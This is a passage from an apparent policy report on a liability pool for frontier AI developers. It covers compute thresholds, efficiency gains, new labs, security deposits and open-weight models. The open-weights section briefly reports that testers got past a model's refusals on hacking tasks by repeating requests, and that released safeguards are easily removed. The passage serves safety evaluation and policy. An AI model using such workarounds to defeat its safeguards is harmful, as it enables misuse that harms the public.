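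Finally, a developer could split the work across training stages or among models. It might train a small model, enlarge it and continue training, which Pistillo and Villalobos estimate saves 20% to 76% of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch. They present this as a potential loophole and give no example of a company using it to avoid a law. California's rule adds up the compute from all the stages if one developer carries them out, but sister companies might still dispute whose compute counts. Developers already commonly split work among models. In June 2025, for example, Anthropic described a research system in which several AI agents handle parts of a task in parallel. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that a hundred small models working together are safer than one large model just because each took less compute to train.

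These techniques matter less when a leading lab uses them. OpenAI would belong to the pool because of its largest models, so its small models would be covered too. The same is true of any lab that distils its own flagship model, at least under rules like California's, where a frontier developer never loses that status. The pool would miss companies that have only ever trained models below the compute threshold.

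### How quickly the required compute falls

Suppose the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of *g* every year. Then:

*compute needed after t years = today's compute ÷ g^t*

If an ability takes 10^26 FLOP to reach today and *g* is 10, it will take 10^25 FLOP a year from now and 10^24 two years from now. Researchers' estimates of *g* range from about 3 to 60.

The low figure comes from a 2024 study in which Anson Ho and others examined 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, so it fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, usually rounded to 3. They counted only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and excluded later stages such as the training that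 teaches a model to reason.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried a different method. They combined results from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. They then looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family Meta had used one training recipe at several sizes, so differences in ability should come from compute alone. On average, ability rose by 0.168 units each time compute grew by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). Among the leading models, ability also rose by 0.297 units a year for reasons that compute did not explain, and the researchers credited this part to better methods. Dividing the second number by the first shows how much compute a year of better methods replaces:

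*g = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6*

The result depends heavily on the Llama models. The first Llama family alone gives a factor of 5, Llama 2 gives 4, and Llama 3.1 gives 20. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 differed so much. Their full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50.

MIRI's estimate is the highest. It is based on the least compute that any model had used, from 2023 to 2025, to reach each of a series of scores on an index of ten tests. The median rate of decline across the scores was 16-fold a year, and an average that gave more weight to scores with better data was about 60-fold.

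Most of the disagreement arises because the researchers were trying to measure different things. Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew to be distilled, to isolate the effect of a model's own final training run. The MIRI study included distilled models, to measure how quickly other developers catch up once someone has shown that an ability is possible. It also counted models at their highest reasoning setting but ignored the extra computation they use, so some of the apparent reduction in training computation actually comes from using more computation when the model runs.

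A few unusual models can distort an estimate of this kind. At one score in the MIRI data, the implied rate was about 30,000-fold a year. When a reader objected that two high-compute models, Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, were driving the results, the author removed both. The weighted average fell to 44-fold a year, and the median stayed at 16. Allowing for other evidence, he expects a rate of 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between 2 and 200. Epoch AI's article, which reviews all of these studies, gives an estimate of about 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

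| Yearly factor (*g*) | Source | Time for 10^26 to fall to 10^25 | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho and others, 2024 study | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 10 | Epoch AI, best guess | 1 year | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 10 months | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 7 months | 2.8 × 10^22 |

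The catch-up rate is more relevant to a pool because it indicates how soon a developer with less compute could repeat what the pool's members have done. A disaster does the same harm whether the developer invented a better algorithm or learned from another lab's model. The weighted average of 60 times a year is probably too high to plan around, since it depends on so few models and newer developers may train specifically for the tests. A rate between 6 and 20 times a year fits the evidence better. At that rate, a developer using a tenth of the compute could match today's frontier abilities in roughly 9 to 16 months.

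Small developers may not receive the full benefit, because some improvements reach their full effect only in large training runs. Epoch AI's article describes an experiment in which replacing an older design with the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. These were tiny runs by current standards, so the pattern may not continue at the frontier. Distillation is also limited, because it requires a stronger model to learn from. A dangerous ability would therefore usually appear first in a pool member's model, and the pool would have some months to prepare before the ability spread to developers outside it.

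### Moving or replacing the line

Lawmakers could cut the American threshold to the EU's 10^25. At the rates in the table, this would keep developers of today's most dangerous models in the pool seven months to two years longer, after which lawmakers would have to cut the threshold again. The number of new members might be manageable. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024. Epoch AI later counted more than 30, but several came from the same few companies, so the cut would have added fewer than 30 developers in mid-2025. How many it would add today is an open question, as is the cost of checking each new member's compute records and ability to pay.

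Some of these companies would reach 10^26 even if the threshold stayed where it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute behind the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a developer starting at 10^25 would pass 10^26 in about 17 months. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that a fixed threshold will eventually cover small firms that may be unable to comply, and a lower threshold would cover them sooner.

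An indexed threshold would change every year by a formula, so lawmakers would not have to keep voting on it, but they would first have to decide what it should follow. A threshold that followed the largest training runs would rise fivefold a year, which would keep membership small but widen the gap below it. A threshold that followed a fixed level of danger would fall by a factor of *g* each year. Membership would then depend on *g*, and the estimates of *g* are too far apart to settle who should join. After two years, as the last column of the table shows, the threshold would be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP if *g* were 3 and 2.8 × 10^22 if *g* were 60, about 400 times lower. A new model the size of DeepSeek's V3, at roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, would be outside the pool in the first case and far inside it in the second. A developer would have good grounds to challenge a $5 billion bill that depended on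 which estimate lawmakers chose.

Lowering the compute threshold also has a practical limit. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Long before that, the pool would have too many potential members to find and bill.

Pistillo and Villalobos would keep the threshold but change what counts towards it. They propose including fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute, adjusting for savings of up to tenfold when a developer has reused another model, and considering the compute used when the model runs. A distilled model that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP could then count as 2 × 10^26 and qualify. This addresses the loopholes directly, but it relies on developers to disclose their methods. The tenfold figure is also rough. Pistillo and Villalobos say that it and their other estimates come from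 experiments that were not designed to measure these savings.

A capability trigger would require a developer to join once its model could do certain things, regardless of how the model was trained. Companies might avoid looking for abilities that would cost them money, so an independent body would have to run the tests. General test scores would be easy to collect, but they are a poor measure of danger and can change with a model's settings. A reader of the MIRI post pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 50 on the index with reasoning switched on and 41 with it off, so a cutoff of 45 would include its developer only if the model were tested with reasoning on. Tests for specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons, would suit a pool better. How many firms they would add depends on where the regulator set the cutoff, and their cost per model is an open question.

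Designation would probably bring the fewest firms into the pool, because officials would have to decide each case separately. Ball and Ramakrishnan think governments will be short of the technical staff to oversee frontier AI for some time, so a regulator might manage only a few cases a year. The regulator would also tend to act after a model's release, and it could not designate a developer it had never heard of. These limits are acceptable if few small developers have dangerous models. Designation will be too slow if *g* is near 16 and many smaller developers can reach, within a year or two, an ability that only a few leading labs have today.

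### A lighter tier for small developers

The pool could also have two tiers. Developers in the lower tier would register, report serious incidents and carry basic insurance, but would owe no retrospective assessment, so another company's disaster could not bankrupt them. A mistake about who belonged in the lower tier would do much less harm than a mistake about full membership, so regulators could set the entry point low.

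The Price-Anderson Act already makes a distinction of this kind for nuclear power. Its second layer applies to electricity-producing reactors with a capacity of at least 100 megawatts, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NRC Issues Final Rule to Increase Maximum Amount of Primary Nuclear Liability*. The current regulation in the eCFR, the US government's online code of federal rules, limits the instalments for each of these reactors to $24,714,000 per accident in any one year. Owners must also guarantee that they can pay. FindLaw lists the accepted guarantees, which include a surety bond, a letter of credit, and a yearly certified statement that the company could produce the cash within three months. An AI start-up that loses money every year could hardly sign such a statement, which is a practical reason to exempt it from assessments.

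Smaller reactors must still carry financial protection, but a separate rule sets the amount. According to FindLaw's *Amount of financial protection required for other reactors*, an operator with several reactors at one location needs only the highest amount required for any one of them, provided the cover extends to all of them. A similar rule for AI would let a developer with ten small models buy one policy for the group.

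The law also counts reactors of 100 to 300 megawatts that share a site as a single reactor, subject to a limit on their combined capacity, according to an older edition reproduced by the online law library Chan Robles. Four 250-megawatt units would therefore be assessed at most about $158 million in total, compared with $632 million for four separate large reactors. Grouping reduces the bill here, whereas an AI pool would group sister companies to stop them from avoiding theirs. The clause also starts at 100 megawatts, so on its wording twelve 80-megawatt reactors could share a site and be assessed nothing, despite having nearly the output of one large plant. An AI pool that judged each training run separately would likewise miss a developer whose runs were each below the threshold but large in total.

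More fundamentally, the comparison with reactors fails because training compute has no fixed relation to harm. A small reactor holds less hazardous material than a large one, so the nuclear exemption covers plants that can generally do less damage, and its 100-megawatt cutoff will mean the same thing in ten years. But distillation can give a small AI model much of a large one's ability, and more efficient training can bring a given dangerous capability below the compute cutoff within a year or two. An AI exemption based on compute alone could therefore end up covering developers as dangerous as the pool's members were when it began.

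Basic insurance would do little about this. If a small developer with $100 million of cover caused a $40 billion disaster, the policy would pay 0.25% of the loss, and the statute would have to decide whether the full members paid the rest. Trout's objection to broad, low-limit mandates also applies, because an insurer with only $100 million at stake has little reason to study a developer closely. The better argument for a lower tier is that it would create a register, so the authorities would know who the small developers were before one of them became dangerous. How many would register depends on the entry point, and the cost of keeping the register is an open question. One way to pay for it is to charge the companies that file, as New York does to cover the running costs of its filing system.

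Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer for dangerous systems behind the frontier. They suggest that a separate set of rules for companies might work while only a manageable number of firms build such systems, but they don't expect that to last if dangerous abilities spread widely. A lower tier has the same limit, but it could work in the meantime if developers had to meet a safety condition to stay in it. Friedman suggests that AI companies could insure each other in layers, with basic cover for firms that meet minimum safety standards and more for firms that do more. A statute could adapt this idea by exempting a small developer from the pool's assessments as long as independent tests found none of a short list of dangerous abilities in its models. The tests would have to be compulsory, or a developer could keep its exemption by never taking them.

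## New entrants

A new lab can spend billions of dollars on a frontier model before it sells anything. If membership in the pool depended on revenue, the lab would be left out while it trained the model, while its staff used the model internally, and for some time after its first sales. The lab would also be among the developers least able to pay a retrospective assessment, so a pool that included it early would need to make sure the money for an assessment was available.

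### A lab with no sales

Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024, after leaving OpenAI, where he was chief scientist. Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* that the company had no product, no revenue and a $32 billion valuation. Nvidia had just made what SSI called a "substantial" investment, which SSI expected to increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months.

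The companies did not disclose the amount. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* repeats The Economist's figures of $5 billion from Nvidia and $8 billion in total funding. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts the total at $7 billion. Nobody outside the company knows how much compute SSI has used, and the amount may still be well short of 10^26 FLOP. The planned expansion could change that quickly. If SSI's present machines needed 300 days to perform 10^26 operations, ten times as much computing power could perform them in 30 days.

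Under the state laws, SSI could become a frontier developer but not a large one, because it has no revenue and its investors' revenue counts only if they control it. A $5 billion investment by Nvidia would buy about 14% of SSI if the company were valued at $32 billion beforehand. The actual price is not public, and investors sometimes negotiate special rights, but a stake of that size would not normally give Nvidia control. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026) names Alphabet as another investor, whose revenue would also be excluded unless it controlled SSI.

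The FRONTIER Act's large tier would exclude SSI for the same reason. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would probably include it, because a lab with billions of dollars in new funding can hardly expand its compute tenfold in a year without planning to spend $1 billion.

Many other young labs have raised money without selling anything. The Economist counted 29 labs founded over two years that had raised a total of $23 billion, and Singh reports that fewer than 35% of them had a commercial product. The 29 labs raised an average of about $800 million each, less than the spending test requires in a single year, so most would probably fall outside that test too. Few of them are likely to be training at the frontier, and a pool has to identify those few early.

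### From the first investment to the first customer

The tests can differ widely for Lab F, the invented developer with high spending and few sales. In this example, it raises $5 billion in January 2027 and spends $2 billion in each of the next two years.

| Date | What happens at Lab F | State test for large developers | Sample $1 billion spending test |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Raises money and plans the year's spending | Outside | Covered |
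| June 2027 | Buys access to a large cluster of chips | Outside | Covered |
| October 2027 | Starts a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Frontier developer, but not large | Covered |
| February 2028 | Staff begin using the finished model | Frontier developer, but not large | Covered |
| September 2028 | Releases the model and earns $10 million by December | Frontier developer, but not large | Covered |
| January 2030 | Has just earned $600 million in 2029 | Large | Covered |

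The revenue test takes effect 27 months after the training run starts and 16 months after the release. F would be outside the pool until then, even though its model had existed for nearly two years.

Fundraising is easy to observe, but it endangers nobody, and a lab may never build what it promised its investors. A statute could reasonably require a lab to register when it raises money and impose financial duties later.

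The compute purchase is stronger evidence. Exame reports that SSI used Google's cloud and TPU chips before it turned to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, so at least two suppliers had some idea of SSI's scale. A law could require suppliers to report very large orders, or to refuse them from unregistered labs. President Biden's rescinded executive order would have required companies to report very large computing clusters to the government. But a supplier sees only how much computing power a customer has, and the customer might use it for thousands of small experiments.

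Full membership should probably begin when a large training run starts. A dangerous model does not exist before then, but soon afterwards the lab may have one that an employee could misuse or a thief could copy. The state definitions already use this moment. However, only the lab knows how much compute it intends to use, and it could claim that it meant to stop at 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Requiring the lab to file a plan before the run, which officials could check against the supplier's records, would make that claim harder to defend.

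Binding developers only at release would be especially risky with a lab like SSI. According to an older JNS report, *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, SSI said it would release nothing until it had developed superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms experts in nearly every field. If it kept to that plan, a duty triggered by release would begin only once the lab had the most capable system in the world. SSI may have changed its plan, since Globes suggested in August 2026 that it could be about to unveil a product, but no confirmed launch appears to have followed by early October.

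### What happens when an entrant cannot pay

Suppose F joined the pool when its training run started, with a weight of 5. Lab C's disaster happens in December 2028 and again leaves a residual loss of $40 billion. F has spent $4 billion of the $5 billion it raised, so it has about $1 billion in assets. The paying members' weights now add up to 85, and F owes 5 ÷ 85 of the loss, or about $2.35 billion. Even if it hands over everything it owns, it defaults on about $1.35 billion.

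| Paying member | Amount owed at first | Amount paid if the others cover F's default |
|---|---|---|
| A | $14.12 billion | $14.63 billion |
| B | $11.76 billion | $12.19 billion |
| D | $7.06 billion | $7.31 billion |
| E | $4.71 billion | $4.88 billion |
| F | $2.35 billion | $1 billion |

If the statute did not make the other members cover the default, victims would lose the $1.35 billion. A still pays less than the $15 billion it would have owed without F, so even a member that defaults reduces A's bill for C's disaster.

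F could also cause a disaster itself, and the others would then have to pay for it. Suppose that the weights reflect the chance of causing a disaster, so that the five older members together are 20 times as likely to cause one as F is, and that every disaster leaves a residual loss of $40 billion. On average, the older members would then pay $40 billion for one disaster caused by F for every 20 they cause themselves. F would contribute $20 billion in all to those 20 if it could pay only $1 billion towards each, and about $49 billion if it could always pay its full share. The older members therefore gain from F's membership if F can pay in full, and lose if it can pay only $1 billion per disaster.

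Creditors might not collect even $1 billion from a new lab after a catastrophe. Trout points out that AI start-ups mostly own algorithms, brands and know-how, which are hard to sell in a bankruptcy. Much of their value also lies in staff, who can leave for a competitor because California does not enforce non-compete clauses. JNS put SSI's staff at about 20 when investors were valuing it at $30 billion. A high valuation shows that a lab may be able to raise money in good times, but creditors could not recover the value that lies in its staff after a catastrophe.

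xAI looks safer in Trout's mid-2025 assessment, partly because of its Colossus supercomputer and partly because of Elon Musk's personal fortune. A pool could seize chips that the company owned. It could not normally reach the founder's money unless he had guaranteed the company's debts.

### Getting the money in advance

The remedy is to ask for security, meaning money or a binding promise that the pool can use if the lab fails to pay. Nobody can provide security for an unlimited debt, so the statute would first need to cap what each lab can owe for one disaster. With a cap of $500 million per unit of weight, F would owe at most $2.5 billion, and its $2.35 billion share of C's disaster is below that.

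Under a letter of credit, a bank would have to pay the pool on demand and could then recover the money from F. A surety bond is a similar promise, usually made by an insurer, who may investigate the claim before paying. At an assumed fee of 2% a year, a letter of credit for the missing $1.35 billion would cost F $27 million annually. But a bank that doubted F's survival would probably want cash as collateral, and by December 2028 F has only $1 billion. In January 2027 it had $5 billion and could have put $2.35 billion in a protected account, though that was nearly half the money it had raised. The pool therefore has to ask for security before the training run, while the lab still has cash.

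American reactor operators must similarly show, when they receive a licence and every year afterwards, that they can pay their retrospective assessments. Besides the bonds, letters of credit and certified cash statements described earlier, they can use government securities held in escrow by a third party. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can also guarantee an operator's payments and recover the money from the operator later. The yearly limit on instalments keeps the amount due immediately small compared with the full assessment.

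An AI pool could use instalments too. If F paid its $2.35 billion over ten years, it would owe $235 million a year, and security for one instalment would be much easier to arrange. That security would protect the pool if F paid late, but not if F collapsed. A reactor operator usually sells electricity to customers who will still need it after an accident elsewhere. F has few customers and spends $2 billion a year, so it might not survive to make the second payment.

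Investor guarantees would reach people with more money. Nvidia agreed to invest only after getting "rare access" to SSI's secret research, according to the announcement Exame describes. If Nvidia also had to guarantee SSI's assessments, it would have a reason to examine the lab's safety as closely as its commercial promise. Making guarantees proportional to ownership would limit the burden. An investor with 14% of F would guarantee about $330 million of F's $2.35 billion share. Venture capital funds would still object, since they normally expect to lose no more than they invest. A rule that applied only to large corporate investors would meet less resistance, but founders could avoid it by raising money from many smaller investors.

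Such guarantees could also conflict with other liability reforms. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, would exempt infrastructure providers from the liability the bill creates and void contracts that force others to indemnify a frontier developer. Nvidia both supplies SSI and has invested in it, so a statute that combined the bill's provisions with pool guarantees would have to state that a guarantee owed to the pool was still valid.

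Prepaid premiums are easier for a new lab to afford, but they accumulate slowly. If a $40 billion residual loss has a 0.5% chance of occurring each year, F's expected share is about $12 million a year. At that rate, collecting the missing $1.35 billion would take more than a century. Commercial insurers would charge much more than the expected cost. Trout estimates, from conversations with insurers, that they might charge 6% to 10% of the policy limit each year for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover. A $300 million policy would then cost $18 million to $30 million a year. That policy would cover harm from the lab's own models, so cover for pool assessments would need separate terms.

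### What insurers and banks require of newcomers

The financial industry has long made new firms share the cost of other firms' failures. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020), an early proposal for AI, drew on that experience to suggest guarantee schemes that the AI industry would fund wholly or partly. The schemes would pay victims who had little chance of winning in court, for example because nobody could have foreseen the harm. Victims of a bankrupt lab face a different problem, but the same fund could cover both groups, and a scheme with some public money could absorb a default like F's.

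State insurance guaranty associations, the model for Friedman's plan, rely on state licensing to keep out firms that cannot pay. An insurer must show that it has enough capital before it can sell policies. Under the model law that most states follow for property and casualty insurance, the association bills members in proportion to their premiums in the previous year, up to a yearly limit. The association can postpone a bill that would push an insurer below its minimum capital.

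Billing by premiums makes sense for a pool of insurers, because a new insurer that has sold no policies has no policyholders whose claims it could fail to pay. A new AI lab may have a dangerous model before it has any revenue, so billing by revenue would suit an AI pool badly. Letting the lab postpone payment would help it survive, but others would have to pay any victims in the meantime.

Deposit insurance relies more on requirements that a new bank must meet before it opens. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation must approve the bank's application, and it generally expects the bank to keep capital equal to at least 8% of its assets for its first three years. The bank then pays regular assessments on its total assets minus its tangible equity, so its payments rise as it grows. Small banks in their first five years pay under a separate schedule that gives even the soundest no discount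 for strong financial results, because regulators have too little history to judge them by.

An AI pool could combine these terms. F would deposit some security before its first large run, add to it each time it trained a larger model, and pay the highest rate for its size until it had several years of independent audits. Charging labs by size alone would not be enough, because it does not reward care. Trout criticises the US oil spill fund for this reason, since its main income is a fixed tax on each barrel.

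### Joining after a disaster

C's competitors might pay for its 2028 disaster in instalments until 2038. The statute would have to specify whether a new lab that joined the pool in 2030 owed part of the remaining balance.

Charging the newcomer would spread the cost more widely but would not improve safety, since the newcomer could not have influenced C. Exempting the newcomer would give it an advantage over A, which would still be paying more than $1 billion a year. Newcomers to American banking have usually been exempt. After Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in 2023, the FDIC recovered most of the cost through a special assessment on the uninsured deposits that banks had reported for the end of 2022. A bank that opened in 2024 had no such deposits, so it owed nothing.

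If the pool has saved money in advance, however, a newcomer gains protection that others paid for. Most American banks paid no deposit insurance premiums between 1996 and 2006 because the funds were already full, and banks that opened in those years got free cover. In response, Congress gave about $4.7 billion in credits to banks that had contributed earlier. An AI pool could avoid this problem by charging an entry fee. If members with a total weight of 100 had saved $5 billion, each unit of weight would represent $50 million. F's fee would be $250 million, perhaps in five yearly payments of $50 million.

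An exemption for newcomers also gives existing members a reason to start over. After C's disaster, E's founders could close their lab, leave a bill of nearly $5 billion unpaid, and open a new company with the same researchers. Courts can sometimes make a successor company pay if it takes over the old one's business or property, but this would be harder if the staff resigned and took only their knowledge with them. A statute could treat a new lab as the old one's successor if it had the same owners or used the old lab's model weights. If only the researchers had moved, the pool would have to rely on the security E had already posted.

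### Leaving the pool

A departing member still has obligations for its share of other labs' disasters and for its own models. The insurance associations have a workable rule for shared losses. Under the model law, an insurer that gives up its licence still owes assessments for insolvencies that occurred before it left. If F withdrew in 2031, a similar rule would keep it liable for its share of disasters that happened before it left, but not later ones.

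Liability for F's own models should last longer, because people may keep using them after the lab closes. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would hold a developer that publishes its weights strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm that occurs within five years of release. Victims would have six years from discovering an injury to sue. Suppose F published a model in March 2029, it caused a disaster in February 2034, and victims discovered their injuries in 2035. They could sue until 2041, twelve years after the release, so F's security would have to remain in place for at least that long.

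A lab that keeps its weights private can shut the model down. After that, new harm could come only from stolen copies or damage already under way, so the lab's liability could end a fixed number of years after the last copy stopped running. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has similarly let closed plants leave the second layer of Price-Anderson once their spent fuel has cooled enough to reduce the danger, but not merely because they have closed and lost their revenue.

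The statute would also need to say who pays when a model causes a disaster after its developer has shut down. If F had dissolved in 2030 and its assets had gone to creditors, only its security would remain. If the statute treated the disaster as a member's, the rest of the pool would also have to pay, and the members could reasonably demand an exit fee from F to cover that risk.

When a lab sells a model, the simplest protection is to keep the lab's security until the buyer provides its own. Reactor owners already need the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's consent to transfer a licence, which lets the regulator check that the new owner can pay. An AI pool would need a similar power over sales of model weights, even when the buyer was too small to qualify for membership. Otherwise a bankrupt lab could sell its most dangerous model to a company that had no obligations to the pool.

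Security would also help if a lab moved abroad. Globes reports that SSI has offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, so it would already have a base abroad if it left the United States. American courts could still reach a deposit in an American bank even if the company moved its staff and computers overseas.

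## Developers that release open weights

Anyone can download, run and change the trained parameters of an open-weight model. A lab cannot take such a model back after publishing it, and by then the pool would have little power over the model or the people using it. The pool would therefore have to settle what the lab owes before the release. It would also have to decide whether the lab alone should pay, because by the time an open model causes a disaster, other people may have modified it, hosted it for download or built it into a product.

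### What a pool loses when a lab publishes

The developer of a closed model controls access to it, so an insurer can require the developer to watch for misuse, ban dangerous customers and switch the model off if something goes badly wrong. A developer that publishes the weights permanently gives up these options, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, an analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests before publishing it, but people with the weights can often undo this training easily. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past these refusals by repeating the request a few times.

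Publishing weights also makes the risk harder to price. A pool could base a closed lab's premium on how much customers use its model, but the developer of an open model doesn't know how many copies exist or what people do with them. If a closed lab stopped paying, the pool could insist that it shut the model down, whereas a published model keeps working whether or not anyone insures it. And if an attacker runs a private copy, the developer has no logs of the attack, so victims may be unable to prove whose model the attacker used.

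The pool would have to do most of its checking before release. Its testers should examine the model with its safeguards removed, since an attacker can remove them. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for American states, would have courts consider whether a developer had done this kind of testing. A lab could also offer the model through its own interface for six months before publishing the weights. The pool would then have a record of attempted misuse while the lab could still respond.

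### Who releases strong open models

Most of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. OpenAI and Google have also published weights, but not those of their best models. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the leading open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, which combines the results of many tests. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, though the margins of error on the two scores overlap.

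In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, in hacking ability only. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a corporate network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. In 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

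Later results suggest that the gap in hacking may be at the upper end of AISI's range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in October 2026, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, also tested how well Moonshot's Kimi K3 could exploit browser flaws. It beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

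Public tests may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Applying that correction to Epoch's general estimate would give a lag of nearly eight months. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up*, take a more favorable view of open models' practical work, and judge GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks for which customers pay Anthropic. After a dangerous ability appears in a member's closed model, a pool should probably expect four to eight months before a similar ability appears in an open one.

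The developers of these open models could easily fall outside the pool. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 each took between 4.2 × 10^24 and 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. That is about a twentieth of the American states' compute threshold. Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5 may have taken more, but Epoch gives no estimates for them.

### Developer, modifier, host or deployer

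The original developer is the best candidate for membership in the pool. It decides whether to release the weights, knows how it trained and tested the model, and usually has more money than the people who adapt its work. But it cannot control what those people do, and it might have to pay for harm that someone else made possible.

Someone who modifies a fairly safe model could make it dangerous by training it on attack code. Requiring every modifier to join the pool would put the cost on the person who added the danger. But a popular model may have thousands of modifiers, many of whom are anonymous and few of whom could pay for a catastrophe.

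Hosts, which are sites such as Hugging Face that store models for others to download, are easier to find, and they can record which account uploaded each model. They have much less information about what a model can do, and they may earn nothing from a free download.

A deployer runs the model for customers, for example as a chatbot or a coding assistant. It can monitor those customers much as a closed lab can, so it is a sensible target for ordinary safety duties. But it is a poor choice for a pool concerned with catastrophes, because a terrorist with a private copy of the model doesn't need a deployer.

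The pool should therefore bind the original developer. It should also bind anyone who modifies the model, but only if they have changed it substantially and have the resources of a serious lab. Existing laws and bills divide responsibility in several other ways.

### The ARCH Act

The fullest American proposal on open weights is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act), a model state bill published in July 2026. Earlier, in a statement to the US Senate, Arnold recommended considering either strict liability for malicious use of open-sourced weights or a duty to keep weights secure.

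The bill applies to harm involving at least 100 deaths, serious injury to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers would be strictly liable and could not argue in their defense that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

A developer counts as a frontier developer if it meets two conditions. It must have carried out or directed a training run above 10^26 FLOP, a figure the bill leaves in square brackets for each state to confirm. It must also develop, maintain or control a frontier model, meaning one that can work in at least two areas of human thought and could cause harm on the scale above.

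The model that causes the harm can be different from the one produced by the large training run. A lab that once trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP could be liable for a much smaller open model if that model was dangerous enough. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of the bill, gives a narrower account in which the covered model itself took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. The difference matters for a company such as OpenAI, whose open model used far less compute.

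The bill does not cover a developer that has never made such a run, however dangerous its models are. That could exclude several leading open developers. The institute's product liability bill has nearly the same definition but joins the two conditions with "or" instead of "and", so it would cover a developer of a dangerous model regardless of compute. If a pool used that wording, though, a developer's membership could remain unsettled until a court case.

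Liability extends to every frontier developer that contributed to a model's dangerous abilities or to how it was made available. This can include the original developer, a developer that materially improved the model and a developer that released the weights. Liability doesn't extend to anyone whose contribution was too remote to be a proximate cause, meaning a cause close enough to the harm to justify liability.

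The bill also counts distillation as a way one model can derive from another, and it doesn't require the first developer's consent. Suppose a small lab secretly trains an open model on the outputs of Lab A's closed model, and the open model causes a catastrophe. Lab A could be strictly liable, while the small lab would not be liable under this act because it never used 10^26 FLOP. A court might find Lab A's role too remote for liability, but a pool statute should settle the question in advance.

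Under **joint and several liability**, victims could collect the full damages from any developer in the chain. Suppose Lab D publishes a model, Lab B improves its biology skills and republishes it, and a hobbyist removes its safeguards. An attacker uses it to cause $10 billion of damage. The hobbyist is not a frontier developer, so only D and B are liable under the act. A court assigns 60% of the responsibility to D and 40% to B, but D has only $2 billion.

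Victims could take the other $8 billion from B, although B's own share is $4 billion. B would then have a $4 billion claim against a bankrupt company, so it would in effect cover D's residual loss, as a pool member would. Labs A, C and E would owe nothing, because they had no part in the model. If D were the only frontier developer in the chain, the victims would go without the $8 billion. The bill creates no pool to cover that loss, requires no insurance and sets no cap.

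The bill's five-year rule for published weights, which runs from release, covers reasonably foreseeable harm from the model and from models that others derive from it. Developers can easily foresee that others may remove safeguards, so they could seldom use that as an excuse.

The bill is less clear about whether liability ends after five years. Another clause makes frontier developers strictly liable for all catastrophic harm that a frontier model causes, with no time limit and whether or not the harm was foreseeable. A victim in the sixth year could rely on that clause, and the developer would argue that the specific rule on open weights should prevail. The open-weight clause also applies to a "high-capability AI model", which the bill never defines. An insurer would want both problems fixed before setting a price.

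Hosts, deployers, cloud companies and businesses that build products on the model are exempt if they are independent of the frontier developers in the chain. Accredited universities are also exempt, even if they publish a highly dangerous model themselves. The act leaves other law in place, so victims could still sue an exempt host or deployer for negligence.

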